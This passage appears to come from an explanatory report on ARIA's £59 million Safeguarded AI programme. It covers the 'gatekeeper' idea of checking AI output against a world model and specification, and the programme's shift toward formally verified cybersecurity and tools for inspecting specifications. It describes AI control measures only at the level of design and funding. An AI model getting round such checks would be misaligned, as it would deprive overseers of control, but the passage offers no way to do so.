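The main test of these ideas has been a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple designed the programme and Ammann now directs it. It started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical economy behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a world model and a specification before anyone acts on it. ARIA hoped this would persuade other countries to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

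The programme has since moved away from both aims. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper because ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking formal models.

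It also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says events disproved this. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

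None of these reasons is a failed attempt to check physical plans against models, but the change means the programme will produce less evidence about whether such checking can work. Some of the earlier projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of these supply chains. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites. A firewall is much closer to seL4 than to a plan for running a hospital, because its designers can specify nearly everything it has to handle.

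Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA* describes the latest funding round, which offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds security software with machine-checked proofs. Applications for the first batch closed on 31 October 2026. The teams must state their assumptions about possible attackers, and a separate team will attack each system. In November the funding agency, ARIA, had not yet announced the winners of its previous cybersecurity call.

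Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is also funding tools that help people inspect both. One would look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases. The thesis still lists energy grids, transport and medical devices as later applications, and leaves open whether there will be another call for them in 2027.
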